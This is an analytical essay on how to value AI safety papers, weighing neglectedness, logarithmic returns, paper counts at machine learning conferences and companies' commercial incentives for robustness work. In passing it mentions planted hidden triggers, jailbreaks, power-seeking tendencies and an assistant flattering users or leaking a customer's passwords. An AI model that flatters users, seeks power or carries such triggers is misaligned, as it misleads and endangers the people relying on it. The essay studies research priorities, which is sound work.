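The percentages cancel when you multiply, which leaves good done per dollar. Neglectedness is the easiest part to calculate. If the world spends $2 million a year on a problem, an extra $20,000 is a 1% increase.

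Suppose the world spends $2 million on finding hidden triggers, solving the problem completely would be worth 1,000 points, and 1% more money would solve another 0.1% of it. A $20,000 grant would then buy one point. Suppose also that the world spends $200 million on adversarial robustness (reliable behaviour on inputs chosen to cause failure), solving it completely would be worth 5,000 points, and 1% more money would solve another 0.2% of it. An extra $2 million would buy ten points, so $20,000 would buy a tenth of a point. Robustness is five times as important and twice as tractable in this example, but the grant does ten times as much good on hidden triggers because robustness already gets 100 times the money.

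Problems differ so much in how neglected they are that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as neglected. A problem that gets $1 million a year, or ten full-time workers, scores 10. One that gets $100 million, or 1,000 workers, scores 6. Unless somebody has searched thoroughly, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million a year, because even obscure problems tend to attract some group the scorer hasn't heard of. The same caution makes sense for an assessor who finds no rivals to a paper in an afternoon's search.

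### Why crowding lowers the value of a dollar

Neglectedness is useful only if extra money achieves less as the total grows. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives an example where it doesn't, a huge pile of rubbish in your backyard. Each load costs about the same to haul away, so $100 removes as much rubbish after your neighbours have spent $10,000 as it would have before. Tractability rises as fast as neglectedness falls, so knowing how much other people have spent doesn't help you decide whether to contribute.

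Cotton-Barratt argues that research fields usually have logarithmic returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in total spending produces about the same benefit. He assumes that a field contains many unrelated problems, that their difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. For example, suppose a field has ten problems that cost $100,000 each to solve, ten that cost $1 million and ten that cost $10 million, all equally valuable. The first ten solutions cost $1 million in total, the next ten cost $10 million, and the last ten cost $100 million, so each group costs ten times as much as the one before and brings the same benefit. If the total benefit after spending R dollars is k × ln R, the next dollar adds about k / R. An extra dollar therefore does a tenth as much in a field that has already received ten times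 the funding.

Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers always pick the problem with the most value for the effort, always pick the easiest problem, or work on every problem in parallel, so the result doesn't depend on them choosing well. Working in parallel departs a little from logarithmic returns. In a model with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising the total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal value to about a quarter, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it to a fifth.

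His argument excludes fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best, because returns would jump when someone made it. This is a serious exception for AI safety, since some researchers think one or two core problems matter more than everything else. He also warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field.

*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight, and that the wider effective altruism movement values it with very little justification. The objection is strongest when someone uses neglectedness alone, without asking why others avoid the topic. *Evaluation Frameworks* adds that the three factors are only a proxy for marginal impact. A funder who can estimate a paper's lead time directly should prefer that estimate.

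### Progress relative to need

Neglect can be measured by counting the dollars or researchers devoted to a topic. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch instead compared the technical progress researchers had made on a topic with how much he thought it needed. He explicitly distinguished progress from "buzz", although he accepted that buzz can predict progress by attracting people.

The two measures can give opposite results. A topic with 2,000 researchers and no useful results is crowded by headcount but neglected by Critch's definition, while a topic on which three researchers have nearly finished the work needed is neglected by headcount but not by Critch's definition.

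Critch gave each of ten existing research areas scores out of ten for how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He also scored how much new work in each area would help with existential safety (preventing existential risk from AI), and how much a researcher concerned about existential safety would learn from the area.

| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (predicted) |
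|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability when conditions change | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage during a task | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
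| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making models' decisions understandable | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for AI | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

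Critch calls the scores entirely subjective and says he deferred to almost nobody in setting them. He judges what a topic needs largely on political grounds, because he thinks technical research helps existential safety mainly by preparing for what governments and the public will demand of AI companies over the next 10 to 30 years. A company can plausibly call a demand impossible if the methods for meeting it are a decade away, but that is harder if the methods already exist. This is why he rates accountability and social choice above robustness and preference learning, which he thought companies already had commercial reasons to fund.

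He found human–robot interaction hardest to score. It was already an established field, but he wanted most AI researchers to move into it, so it was still much smaller than he thought necessary. For readers who wanted to shape a small, young field, he would have lowered the three neglect scores to 4, 3 and 2. The measure therefore depends on the reader's goals as well as the state of the topic.

Critch's scores also can't replace the third ratio in the framework. Under that ratio, a topic with half the spending is twice as neglected, but Critch's scale doesn't imply that a dollar does twice as much on an area that scores 8 as on one that scores 4.

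### Safety papers at machine learning conferences

Counts of papers are the best current evidence of how much attention a topic gets. One count, published on the LessWrong forum in 2026, covers papers accepted from 2019 on at the three largest machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put it in one of four classes: safety (frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) as safety.

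| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The compilers then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or just a mention. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to one of these groups, though nine papers are too few for the percentage to mean much. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve had one, or 16%. The groups on the list produce far more papers than they used to, but researchers with no visible link to them now write most of the field's conference papers.

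These totals leave out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, and the compilers think they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. The totals also count papers rather than effort. But growth from 31 papers to 999 in five years is large enough to affect valuations. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra paper on an average safety topic is now worth about a thirtieth of what it was worth in 2021. However, AI systems have also become much more capable, so a funder could reasonably believe that the need for safety work has grown almost as fast as the literature. In that case, neglect by Critch's definition would have fallen only a little.

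The counts also help in valuing old papers. The relevant count for estimating the lead time of a 2019 result is the nine safety papers from that year, not the 999 from 2026.

### Critch's predictions in 2026

The counts fit the two clearest contrasts in Critch's forecast. He expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 6 to 2 by 2030, and it is now the largest safety topic in the count, with 657 papers. He expected agent foundations to stay neglected because academic work on it had hardly grown, and it has 27 papers. Many agent foundations results appear only on forums, so 27 is too low, but hardly by enough to close the gap.

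Fairness research is also consistent with his forecast. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, which together almost tripled in size between 2020 and 2025. The conferences on ethics and society, the main venues for fairness research, grew slightly faster, from 138 papers to 459. The LessWrong count has no separate categories for side effects, human–robot interaction, social choice or accountability, so it can't be used to test Critch's predictions for those areas.

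All of this is evidence about buzz, which Critch said he wasn't scoring. The difference matters for interpretability. In an essay that builds on a 2021 paper, Dan Hendrycks and a co-author gave safety problems one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Transparency, their name for roughly the same area, got three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. They wrote that it had a large, well-funded community but had repeatedly missed its own goals, such as finding a function that another person had deliberately planted in a model. If that is still true, the area is crowded but hasn't made much of the progress it needs, and a score of 2 in 2030 would be too low by Critch's definition. Paper counts don't measure that progress, so an assessor would have to ask what developers can now learn from interpretability tools that they couldn't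 learn in 2020.

### Help from researchers who aren't trying to help

Headcounts of safety researchers also leave out people who make progress on a safety problem while working on something else. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing. Few researchers work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, but most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours counts only direct effort in neglectedness and adjusts tractability for indirect effort, because doubling the direct effort achieves less if other people have already tried the promising approaches.

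*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 essay by Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tries to estimate indirect effort for AI safety. Leech starts with the number of academic computer scientists who work on AI, which he puts at 84,000 to 103,000, and multiplies it by the share of their work that is relevant to the long-term problem:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI work about capabilities, and S is the share about short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, such as making a product less likely to fail on noisy data. SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. The calculation then discounts this adjacent work by 80%, on the assumption that a unit of it is worth a fifth as much as a unit aimed directly at advanced AI.

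Leech tells readers to put in their own percentages, so the following ones are only an illustration. Let C be 80%, CS 5%, S 5% and SL 10%. Then

SR = (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.009.

With 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 810 people, or 162 after the discount. For comparison, Leech counts about 110 AI researchers in Larks's 2019 review of the safety organisations. On these figures, academia contributed somewhat more to AI safety than the safety organisations did, even though its contribution was unintended.

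Leech meant his estimate to be conservative, so he left out industry, other academic fields, and the advantages that senior academics have in training students and influencing policy. But the formula depends heavily on SL, the share of short-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem, because SL appears in both terms. If SL is only 2%, the estimate falls from 162 people to 32. Anyone who thinks that safety for advanced AI is a different kind of problem will put SL near zero, and then the number of academics hardly affects the estimate.

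Most of the commenters' objections were about the discount. A safety researcher who posts as Buck thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would contribute little to its core problems. He guessed that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which he said implied a discount well above 80%. In the example above it would be about 94%. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and Buck named two from the safety community in a single recent year that seemed more significant. Another commenter thought that working without knowledge of existential risk might reduce the value of relevant work by only 10%, but would not have been surprised if the reduction were 98%.

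Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the main point but observed that nearly every cause gets indirect help, so this help should lower AI safety's priority only if AI safety gets more of it than other causes do. Another commenter made the same point by arguing that animal welfare isn't a crowded cause just because universities employ many zoologists.

Leech later wrote that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, which seems about right. An 80% discount was probably too generous to academia, but the right discount is below 100%, and even 2% of a field that size is a useful contribution. For valuing papers, his forecast matters more than his estimate. He expected ordinary academic incentives eventually to produce more safety work than the dedicated organisations, and conference counts suggest that this has happened, at least in number of papers. Todd's reply doesn't apply here,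 because whether thousands of newcomers are about to arrive affects how long a given result would otherwise take to appear, though it may not affect how AI safety ranks against other causes.

### Where the topic ends

Each of these counts depends on what the counter means by safety. Silva counted papers mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems and got 6.4% for 2025. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts at a similar set of conferences for keywords on topics that include toxic language and factual errors, and got about 12% for the same year. The LessWrong count includes only papers with a link to a safety organisation or funder, and gives 1.3% of accepted papers for 2026. The field could look about nine times as neglected to a funder using the narrowest of these definitions as to one using the broadest.

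Papers on the border between two fields can also be counted in either one. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by whether their wording matched a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms. It found 2,874 with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. Counting those 609 papers as safety papers makes the safety literature 21% larger.

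80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, as malaria does compared with global health, and that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. Suppose a topic worth 1,000 points gets $10 million a year, and one question within it, worth 50 points, gets $100,000. Assume that 1% more money solves another 0.1% of either. Then $1,000 buys 0.01 points if spent across the whole topic and 0.05 points if spent on the question, which makes the question five times as cost-effective. But an applicant might combine the importance of the whole topic with the neglectedness of the question and claim 1 point for the same $1,000, which is 20 times too much. This mistake is easy to make in grant proposals that open with human extinction and then describe a question that only two people study.

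It is still right to define a topic narrowly when the question is separate and important in itself. Hendrycks and his co-author gave adversarial robustness their lowest neglectedness rating, but noted that academics rarely study it in large systems because they lack the computing power. They gave the same rating to work on whether models' stated confidence is accurate, although very few people were testing this against an adversary. Hidden triggers got the middle rating. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that only ten of about 18,000 papers in 2025 were on how generative AI affects people's thinking and mental health. Silva found that eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities, and argues that the usual definition of safety keeps harms to such communities outside the field. In these cases, a funder who marked down every paper on a crowded topic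 would miss some of the least replaceable work.

A commenter on Leech's essay distinguished research topics that are substitutes from those that are complements. Debate and amplification are two proposals for using AI to help people supervise stronger AI, so if one works, neglecting the other may not matter much. Alignment and robustness are complements, because a system is unsafe if it has bad goals or if it fails under pressure. When a problem has several necessary parts, the least developed one limits the value of the others, however many papers the field produces overall.

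New topics may not follow the logarithmic rule. 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at very small scales, but it isn't sure, because early work also shows whether a problem is solvable. One forum commenter gives the example of a COVID vaccine. When the virus emerged, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because making and distributing billions of doses costs far more. A paper that is too small to solve anything can still be worth funding if it persuades others to work on the problem, as Steinhardt believed the first verification papers did. The LessWrong count includes two conference papers on the welfare of AI systems. A third could be unusually valuable, or it could achieve nothing unless another twenty follow, and the topic is equally neglected in both cases.

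## Whether robustness and other commercially rewarded topics deserve low weight

Companies pay for some safety work because their products would fail without it. Robustness is the usual example, since it is hard to sell a car that can't cope with rain or an assistant that emails a customer's passwords to a stranger. If companies will solve such problems anyway, donors who pay for the same work achieve little, however serious the problems are.

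The argument has five steps.

1. Companies can't sell AI products that break when conditions change.
2. They will therefore pay for robustness research, whether or not anybody worries about catastrophe.
3. That research will solve the problem before the need for a solution becomes urgent.
4. So a robustness paper by a safety researcher brings the result forward only a little.
5. Credit rises with lead time, so the paper deserves little credit.

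Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, and steps 4 and 5 follow from the discount if step 3 is true. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, the claim that paid research will succeed and will do so in time.

### Problems that companies will solve for themselves

Critch gives out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, the joint lowest score among his ten areas. His reasons are that companies will mostly use the progress to deploy AI faster, which is a worry about harm, and that people in the area rarely think at length about how society works. He makes the commercial argument separately, to explain why he expects the area never to become neglected.

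In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch says that research on robustness is "frankly, not at all" differentially useful against existential risk, because industry has so many reasons to do it. He sees no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon will release products without thinking about whether they are robust.

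He says the same of alignment in the narrow sense of making one system do what one customer wants. By his account, academics neglected this problem while AI made little money, although the concept dates from 2002. He says they took it up when it became profitable, and that existential risk had little to do with it.

Interpretability was an intermediate case. In 2020, Critch knew of no large company beating its rivals through better tools for seeing inside its models, and he saw no advertisements for "transparency engineers", but he expected such engineers to be in high demand within ten years. If he was right, the commercial argument applies much more to interpretability papers from 2026 than to those from 2018, so an assessor has to consider what companies wanted when the paper came out.

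He expects problems that are "both hard and not profitable" to stay neglected. His main example is getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A country can make rules for every self-driving car on its roads, but no authority can do the same for AI systems worldwide. He compares this to an American patient who gets a large bill because nobody checked the insurance. The doctor, administrator, insurer and patient could each have prevented the bill, and none of them wanted it, but preventing it wasn't clearly anyone's job.

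Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the economic version of the argument. They quote an earlier paper that calls extinction risks market failures, because a person who pays to reduce the risk gets no perceptible benefit. They still include topics that others will pursue, and write that many of their 29 research directions will probably attract researchers for reasons unrelated to existential safety. For Critch, then, the commercial argument lowers a topic's priority without disqualifying it, whereas Riedel and Deibel's database used a similar argument to exclude papers.

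In the 2018 review of safety organisations, Larks applied the argument to self-driving cars and predicted that private companies would solve the safety problem on their own, because any tragedy would be local and the companies had strong incentives. It matters that the harm is local because a crash harms a few people, everyone can see which company made the car, and the company has a chance to fix the fault before the next crash. It would have no such chance if the first failure harmed millions of people.

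Even if the whole argument is right about robustness, it justifies only a moderate discount. On the earlier estimates, a robustness paper like Hendrycks's has an average lead of about two and a half years, compared with 6.2 years for an important result on a quieter topic. Over a ten-year horizon, the first keeps 25% of its undiscounted value and the second 62%, so commercial interest on this scale cuts a paper's credit by about 60%. A robustness paper worth three times as much before the discount would still be worth more after it.

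### The record of robustness research

If companies' money solved robustness problems quickly, heavy spending should have produced clear progress by now. It largely has for natural changes, such as blur, bad weather or an unfamiliar street. Ren and colleagues measured correlations showing that larger models handle many of these better without special training. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, which supports Larks's prediction, although progress was slow. In 2022, Hendrycks and a co-author noted that Tesla had still not solved the problem despite collecting petabytes of driving data.

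Robustness to deliberate attacks is different. In 2021, forecasters predicted how well the best systems would do about a year later on four benchmarks, one of which measured this kind of robustness.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Specialist knowledge | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
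| CIFAR-10 under attack | Labelling small pictures after an attacker has changed them slightly | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only one of the four to fall short of its forecast. The best defended classifier still mislabeled a third of the pictures after they were tampered with, whereas ordinary classifiers label nearly all the untampered pictures correctly. The shortfall was under four points and covers a single year, so it is weak evidence by itself. The contrast with mathematics is stronger evidence, because the same industry was making much faster progress there than expected.

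Researchers who know the field describe it similarly. Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt and a colleague wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that defences were struggling to keep up with attacks. In the later essay, Hendrycks and his co-author gave adversarial robustness their top rating for importance and a middling one for tractability. They said that general progress in AI barely helps with it, and that making models robust by scaling alone was too expensive even against very simple attackers. They added that no model matched human robustness even on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These researchers work on robustness and have some interest in calling it unsolved. But *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues for putting effort elsewhere and agrees that heavy attention to adversarial robustness has brought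 only modest progress.

Language models are a harder test of the premise, because the companies that sell them have obvious reasons to prevent misuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires*, a position paper from February 2025, says that research on defending the models risks "treading water" because researchers chase benchmark scores without rigorous evaluation or clear criteria. It argues that this led to a series of improvised defences that worked only while attackers didn't know the details.

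A position paper that calls for a change of direction has reason to describe its field pessimistically, and the field has advanced since it was published. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' automated researchers made models more resistant to jailbreaks and hidden instructions, but their scores came from public benchmarks, the kind of evidence the position paper criticises. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against an attacker who has studied the defence.

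### What an unsolved problem implies for credit

An unsolved problem can still have hundreds of people working on it, and most of their papers are easy to replace. If a paper raises the best score on a benchmark by one point, another team will probably do the same within months. So the fact that companies haven't solved robustness isn't enough reason to give robustness papers full credit.

A real solution would be much harder to replace. Suppose researchers have worked hard on a problem for ten years without solving it. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1/(10 + 2), or about 8%, that they will solve it next year. At that rate, if a paper solved the problem today, the median time until someone else would have solved it is about eight years. Repeated failure by researchers working hard on a problem is therefore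 evidence that any paper that solves it has a long lead.

The record is also evidence that the next project will fail. If 100 projects a year share the 8% chance equally, each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the solution. So the record supports giving a lot of credit to finished papers that made a breakthrough, and much less to a grant for a 101st project.

FAR AI also raises the possibility that even superintelligent systems will remain vulnerable to attack. It therefore favours what it calls fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that keep AI systems safe even though parts of them are easy to fool. It considers this area highly neglected. If such methods work, society needs less adversarial robustness, and robustness papers lose value however far ahead of other work they are.

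### Why companies stop short

In a 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition makes companies build systems that are partly robust, but not systems that withstand events unlike those they have encountered before. One of their examples is the stop sign. Most stop signs look alike, but some are tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and a car should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down or that is printed on a shirt. A carmaker can greatly improve its cars' average performance without teaching them to handle all of these cases.

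An invented example shows how this affects spending. Suppose a company's assistant handles a billion requests a year, and one in a thousand goes wrong in an ordinary way that costs the company $10 in refunds and lost customers. These failures cost it $10 million a year, so a fix that halves them is worth $5 million a year. Suppose the assistant also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss from the disaster is $100 million a year. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 million a year.

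The company therefore has as much reason to halve its ordinary errors as to prevent the disaster, although preventing the disaster is worth 20 times as much to everyone. It is also likely to start with the ordinary errors, because it can learn from a million of them every year and will almost certainly not see the disaster in the first five years.

Some companies may do better than this. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive in the founding of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They left such values out of their analysis because it is unclear how values affect which research companies choose, and because companies may care more about profit as the stakes grow.

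Competition can push a company into taking a risk even when a disaster would clearly harm it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Boeing took shortcuts on the design of its 737 MAX airliner to keep up with competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They also think regulation is a poor substitute for foresight, because governments usually impose strict safety rules only after a catastrophe. But the 737 MAX supports the other side in one respect. The crashes that exposed its fault were terrible but limited, so investigators could study the fault and others could learn from it.

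Better safety can also make a product worse. Hendrycks and his co-author wrote in 2022 that training image classifiers to resist attack greatly reduced their accuracy on normal pictures. Researchers were reducing this loss of accuracy, but while any remains, a company that adopts the method gives its customers more errors every day in exchange for protection they may never notice. The commercial argument holds only where safety helps sales, which is often true of robustness to natural changes and often false of robustness to attacks.

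Companies may also start too late. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in its development. A company that responds only once failures have become expensive will have made most of those decisions already. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people need time to find the flaws in safety methods. Alfred Kempe's published proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, stood for years before someone noticed a mistake. An eight-month lead on a defence therefore also gives others eight more months to try to break it, a benefit the lead-time model leaves out.

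Finally, a company may solve the problem and keep the solution private. Suppose a company that handles 40% of all AI use already has a private method for finding hidden triggers when Team A publishes its own, and the rest of the industry would otherwise have waited three years for one. Team A's method would be worth 60 points if nobody already had one, so with a ten-year horizon the paper's credit is 60 × 0.6 × 3/10, or about 11 points. An assessor who didn't know about the private method would give it 18. An assessor who heard that industry had already solved the problem might give it none, which is a larger error.

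Private defences are also harder to trust, because outsiders can't test them. The position paper on language models found that secrecy had hidden the weakness of many defences. A published method that thousands of people have attacked may be more useful than an equally good private one, even to the company that owns the private one.

Publishing also helps regulators. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that regulators can set higher standards if researchers have already found ways to meet them. Critch uses the same idea to argue for accountability research, but not for out-of-distribution robustness, because he thinks companies will pursue that anyway. However, companies' own interest in robustness doesn't extend to rare disasters and determined attackers, so his reasoning supports publishing methods that a regulator could require for those cases.

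### What companies published

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studied which safety topics companies cover. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024 on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers to one category.

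| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (deliberately flawed models for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

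The top three areas account for 60 of the 80 papers, which broadly fits Critch's 2020 predictions. Companies were publishing on learning what people want, on interpretability and on robustness, but nothing on the safety of interacting AI systems, the problem he most expected them to neglect.

Publication counts can mislead because companies don't publish some of their work. They may want to keep an advantage over competitors, or they may not bother to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that some robustness research is safer unpublished, since attackers could learn from it, while publishing interpretability research causes few problems. A count of ten papers may therefore understate how much work the companies were doing on robustness.

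To allow for this, they also considered three incentives for each area: reputation, regulation and whether the work makes products more useful. They didn't expect incentives to grow much in three areas with few or no papers: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Controlling untrusted AIs had no papers either, but they left it off this list. Team A's collection of 200 models with planted triggers would probably count as model organisms, so companies were unlikely to have done similar work, although university researchers might have.

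Commercial incentives also differ within a category of research. Training chatbots on human feedback already helps companies avoid embarrassing answers. Debate and amplification, two proposals for supervising stronger AI, belong to the same category but were too undeveloped to help with current products. A funder who gave the whole category low weight because companies had written 31 papers on it would also give low weight to the work that companies had least reason to do.

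The counts stop in July 2024, and one or two papers would change the lower half of the table a lot. Companies have probably begun studying more topics since then, given that Chen and colleagues' study for Anthropic covered deception and power seeking. The table is therefore better evidence for valuing a paper from 2023 than for planning a grant in 2027.

### Four questions about the companies' own fix

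Commercial appeal alone therefore does not settle how much weight a topic's papers deserve. An assessor should ask four questions about the fix that companies would probably produce without a given paper.

- Do companies gain from the fix?
- Does the failure show itself before it becomes catastrophic?
- Does the fix carry over to stronger AI systems?
- Does it come in time?

The third question comes from a warning in Critch and Krueger's report that solutions that generalise from today's systems to stronger ones can help with existential safety, but those that don't may create a false sense of security. In that case a company's fix could be worse than no fix, because people would stop looking for a better one.

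The commercial argument holds only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If each answer has an 80% chance of being yes, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are yes is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Companies may therefore fail to deliver what safety requires even if a topic looks well covered at every step.

For some topics, the first question is enough. Hendrycks and his co-author recommend research on making models averse to gaining power, but expect such models to be less valuable commercially, and especially in war, so companies have little reason to do this research. They also have little reason to work on cooperation between different companies' AI systems, because each company would pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others. Flattery is harder to judge. A company wants its assistant to be accurate, but customers may also enjoy hearing that they are right, so the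 company may prefer to reduce only the flattery that people notice.

For self-driving in the rain, the answer to the first two questions is yes, and the answer to the fourth is probably yes. The third question, whether the fix carries over to more powerful systems, matters less here because a car that handles rain is useful either way. Someone who values the paper only for its effect on existential risk should still ask the third question. If the answer is no, both the paper and the companies' fix are worth less by that standard.

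Two of the papers that Steinhardt wanted Riedel and Deibel to treat fairly, AugMix (a training method for image classifiers) and Wong and Kolter's verification paper, lead to nearly opposite answers. Each probability below is a rough guess, conditional on a yes to the questions above it.

| Question about the companies' fix | AugMix | Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies gain? | 95%: users' photos are often blurred or noisy | 40%: few customers ask for a proof, and robust training tends to lower accuracy |
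| Does the failure show early? | 95%: it causes everyday errors | 30%: it may appear only when somebody attacks |
| Does the fix carry over? | 80%: larger models already cope better with natural changes | 30%: a patch for one attack leaves others open |
| Does it come in time? | 90%: most natural changes are already familiar | 60%: nobody knows when serious attacks will start |
| All four | 65% | 2% |

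DeepMind researchers helped write AugMix, which is direct evidence that a company wanted the result. DeepMind also published follow-ups to Wong's work, so the first figure for Wong and Kolter shouldn't be near zero. However, DeepMind declared an interest in AI safety, and a paper from its researchers doesn't show that Google needed proofs for its products.

These answers justify a substantial commercial discount for AugMix and almost none for Wong and Kolter's paper. Wong and Kolter's paper still isn't four times as valuable as AugMix, or even twice, because companies aren't the only rivals. A similar paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already cut its average lead to about three years, which leaves 30% of its undiscounted value over a ten-year horizon. AugMix, as one of Hendrycks's papers, keeps about 25%.

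So the two papers end up with similar discounts for different reasons. AugMix is replaceable partly because companies wanted it, and Wong and Kolter's method is replaceable because another academic team was close to it. If that team turned out to have started only after reading Wong and Kolter's paper, the paper would keep about 62% of its value. No discovery about academics would change AugMix's discount much as long as companies wanted the same thing.

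The undiscounted values could still differ a great deal. Wong and Kolter's paper may deserve extra credit for drawing other groups into verification, as Steinhardt believes. But the third question also applies to the paper's method, which proves that small changes to an input can't fool a network. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against concentrating too heavily on small changes, because real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to them. Hendrycks and his co-author add that there was little exchange between robustness research on images and on text. If nobody can extend the proofs to the attacks that matter for language models, the paper's long lead over companies, which never wanted such proofs, is worth very little.

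## When an earlier safety result does harm

The estimates so far assume that an early safety result can't do harm unless it also makes AI more capable. Some researchers argue that even a result that only improves safety can do harm by arriving early, because companies release powerful systems sooner once a problem looks solved. If they are right, a long lead time can lower a paper's value.

### Earlier releases and less time for treaties

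In 2020, Critch argued that progress in aligning AI systems with their owners' wishes speeds up the release of powerful systems, leaving countries less time to agree on treaties about their use. Better alignment also doesn't remove the risks that worry him most, which come from interactions between systems with different owners.

His argument depends on how companies decide when to release. Suppose a company releases an assistant once its reliability reaches 90 points. The assistant is at 70 and gains ten points a year, so the release is two years away. A paper that immediately adds five points brings the release forward by six months. The assistant is no more reliable on release day than it would have been without the paper, so the paper's only effect is to remove six months of preparation.

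A reader suggested to Critch that companies might instead weigh several qualities together. Suppose the company releases when reliability and speed add up to 150 points, and speed is at 40 and also gains ten a year. Without the paper, the company releases in two years with a reliability of 90. The paper moves the release three months earlier and raises reliability at release to 92.5, so the public has less time to prepare but gets a safer product. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real release decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor.

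Critch doesn't call this research harmful overall. He scored robustness low because he doesn't expect it to help much, and he said he wasn't asking anyone to fear it on the grounds that it might speed up AI.

Other readers thought alignment research could help governments. Companies may release badly aligned systems whatever researchers do, and a government can forbid this more easily if good alignment methods exist. Critch himself makes a similar argument about research on fairness and interpretability. Systems that reliably do what people want could also help negotiators draft agreements, which would make up for some of the lost time.

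### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risks for many years, felt bad without knowing why on hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai's eventual explanation became the 2025 LessWrong post *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*.

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy one, while a legible problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving it.

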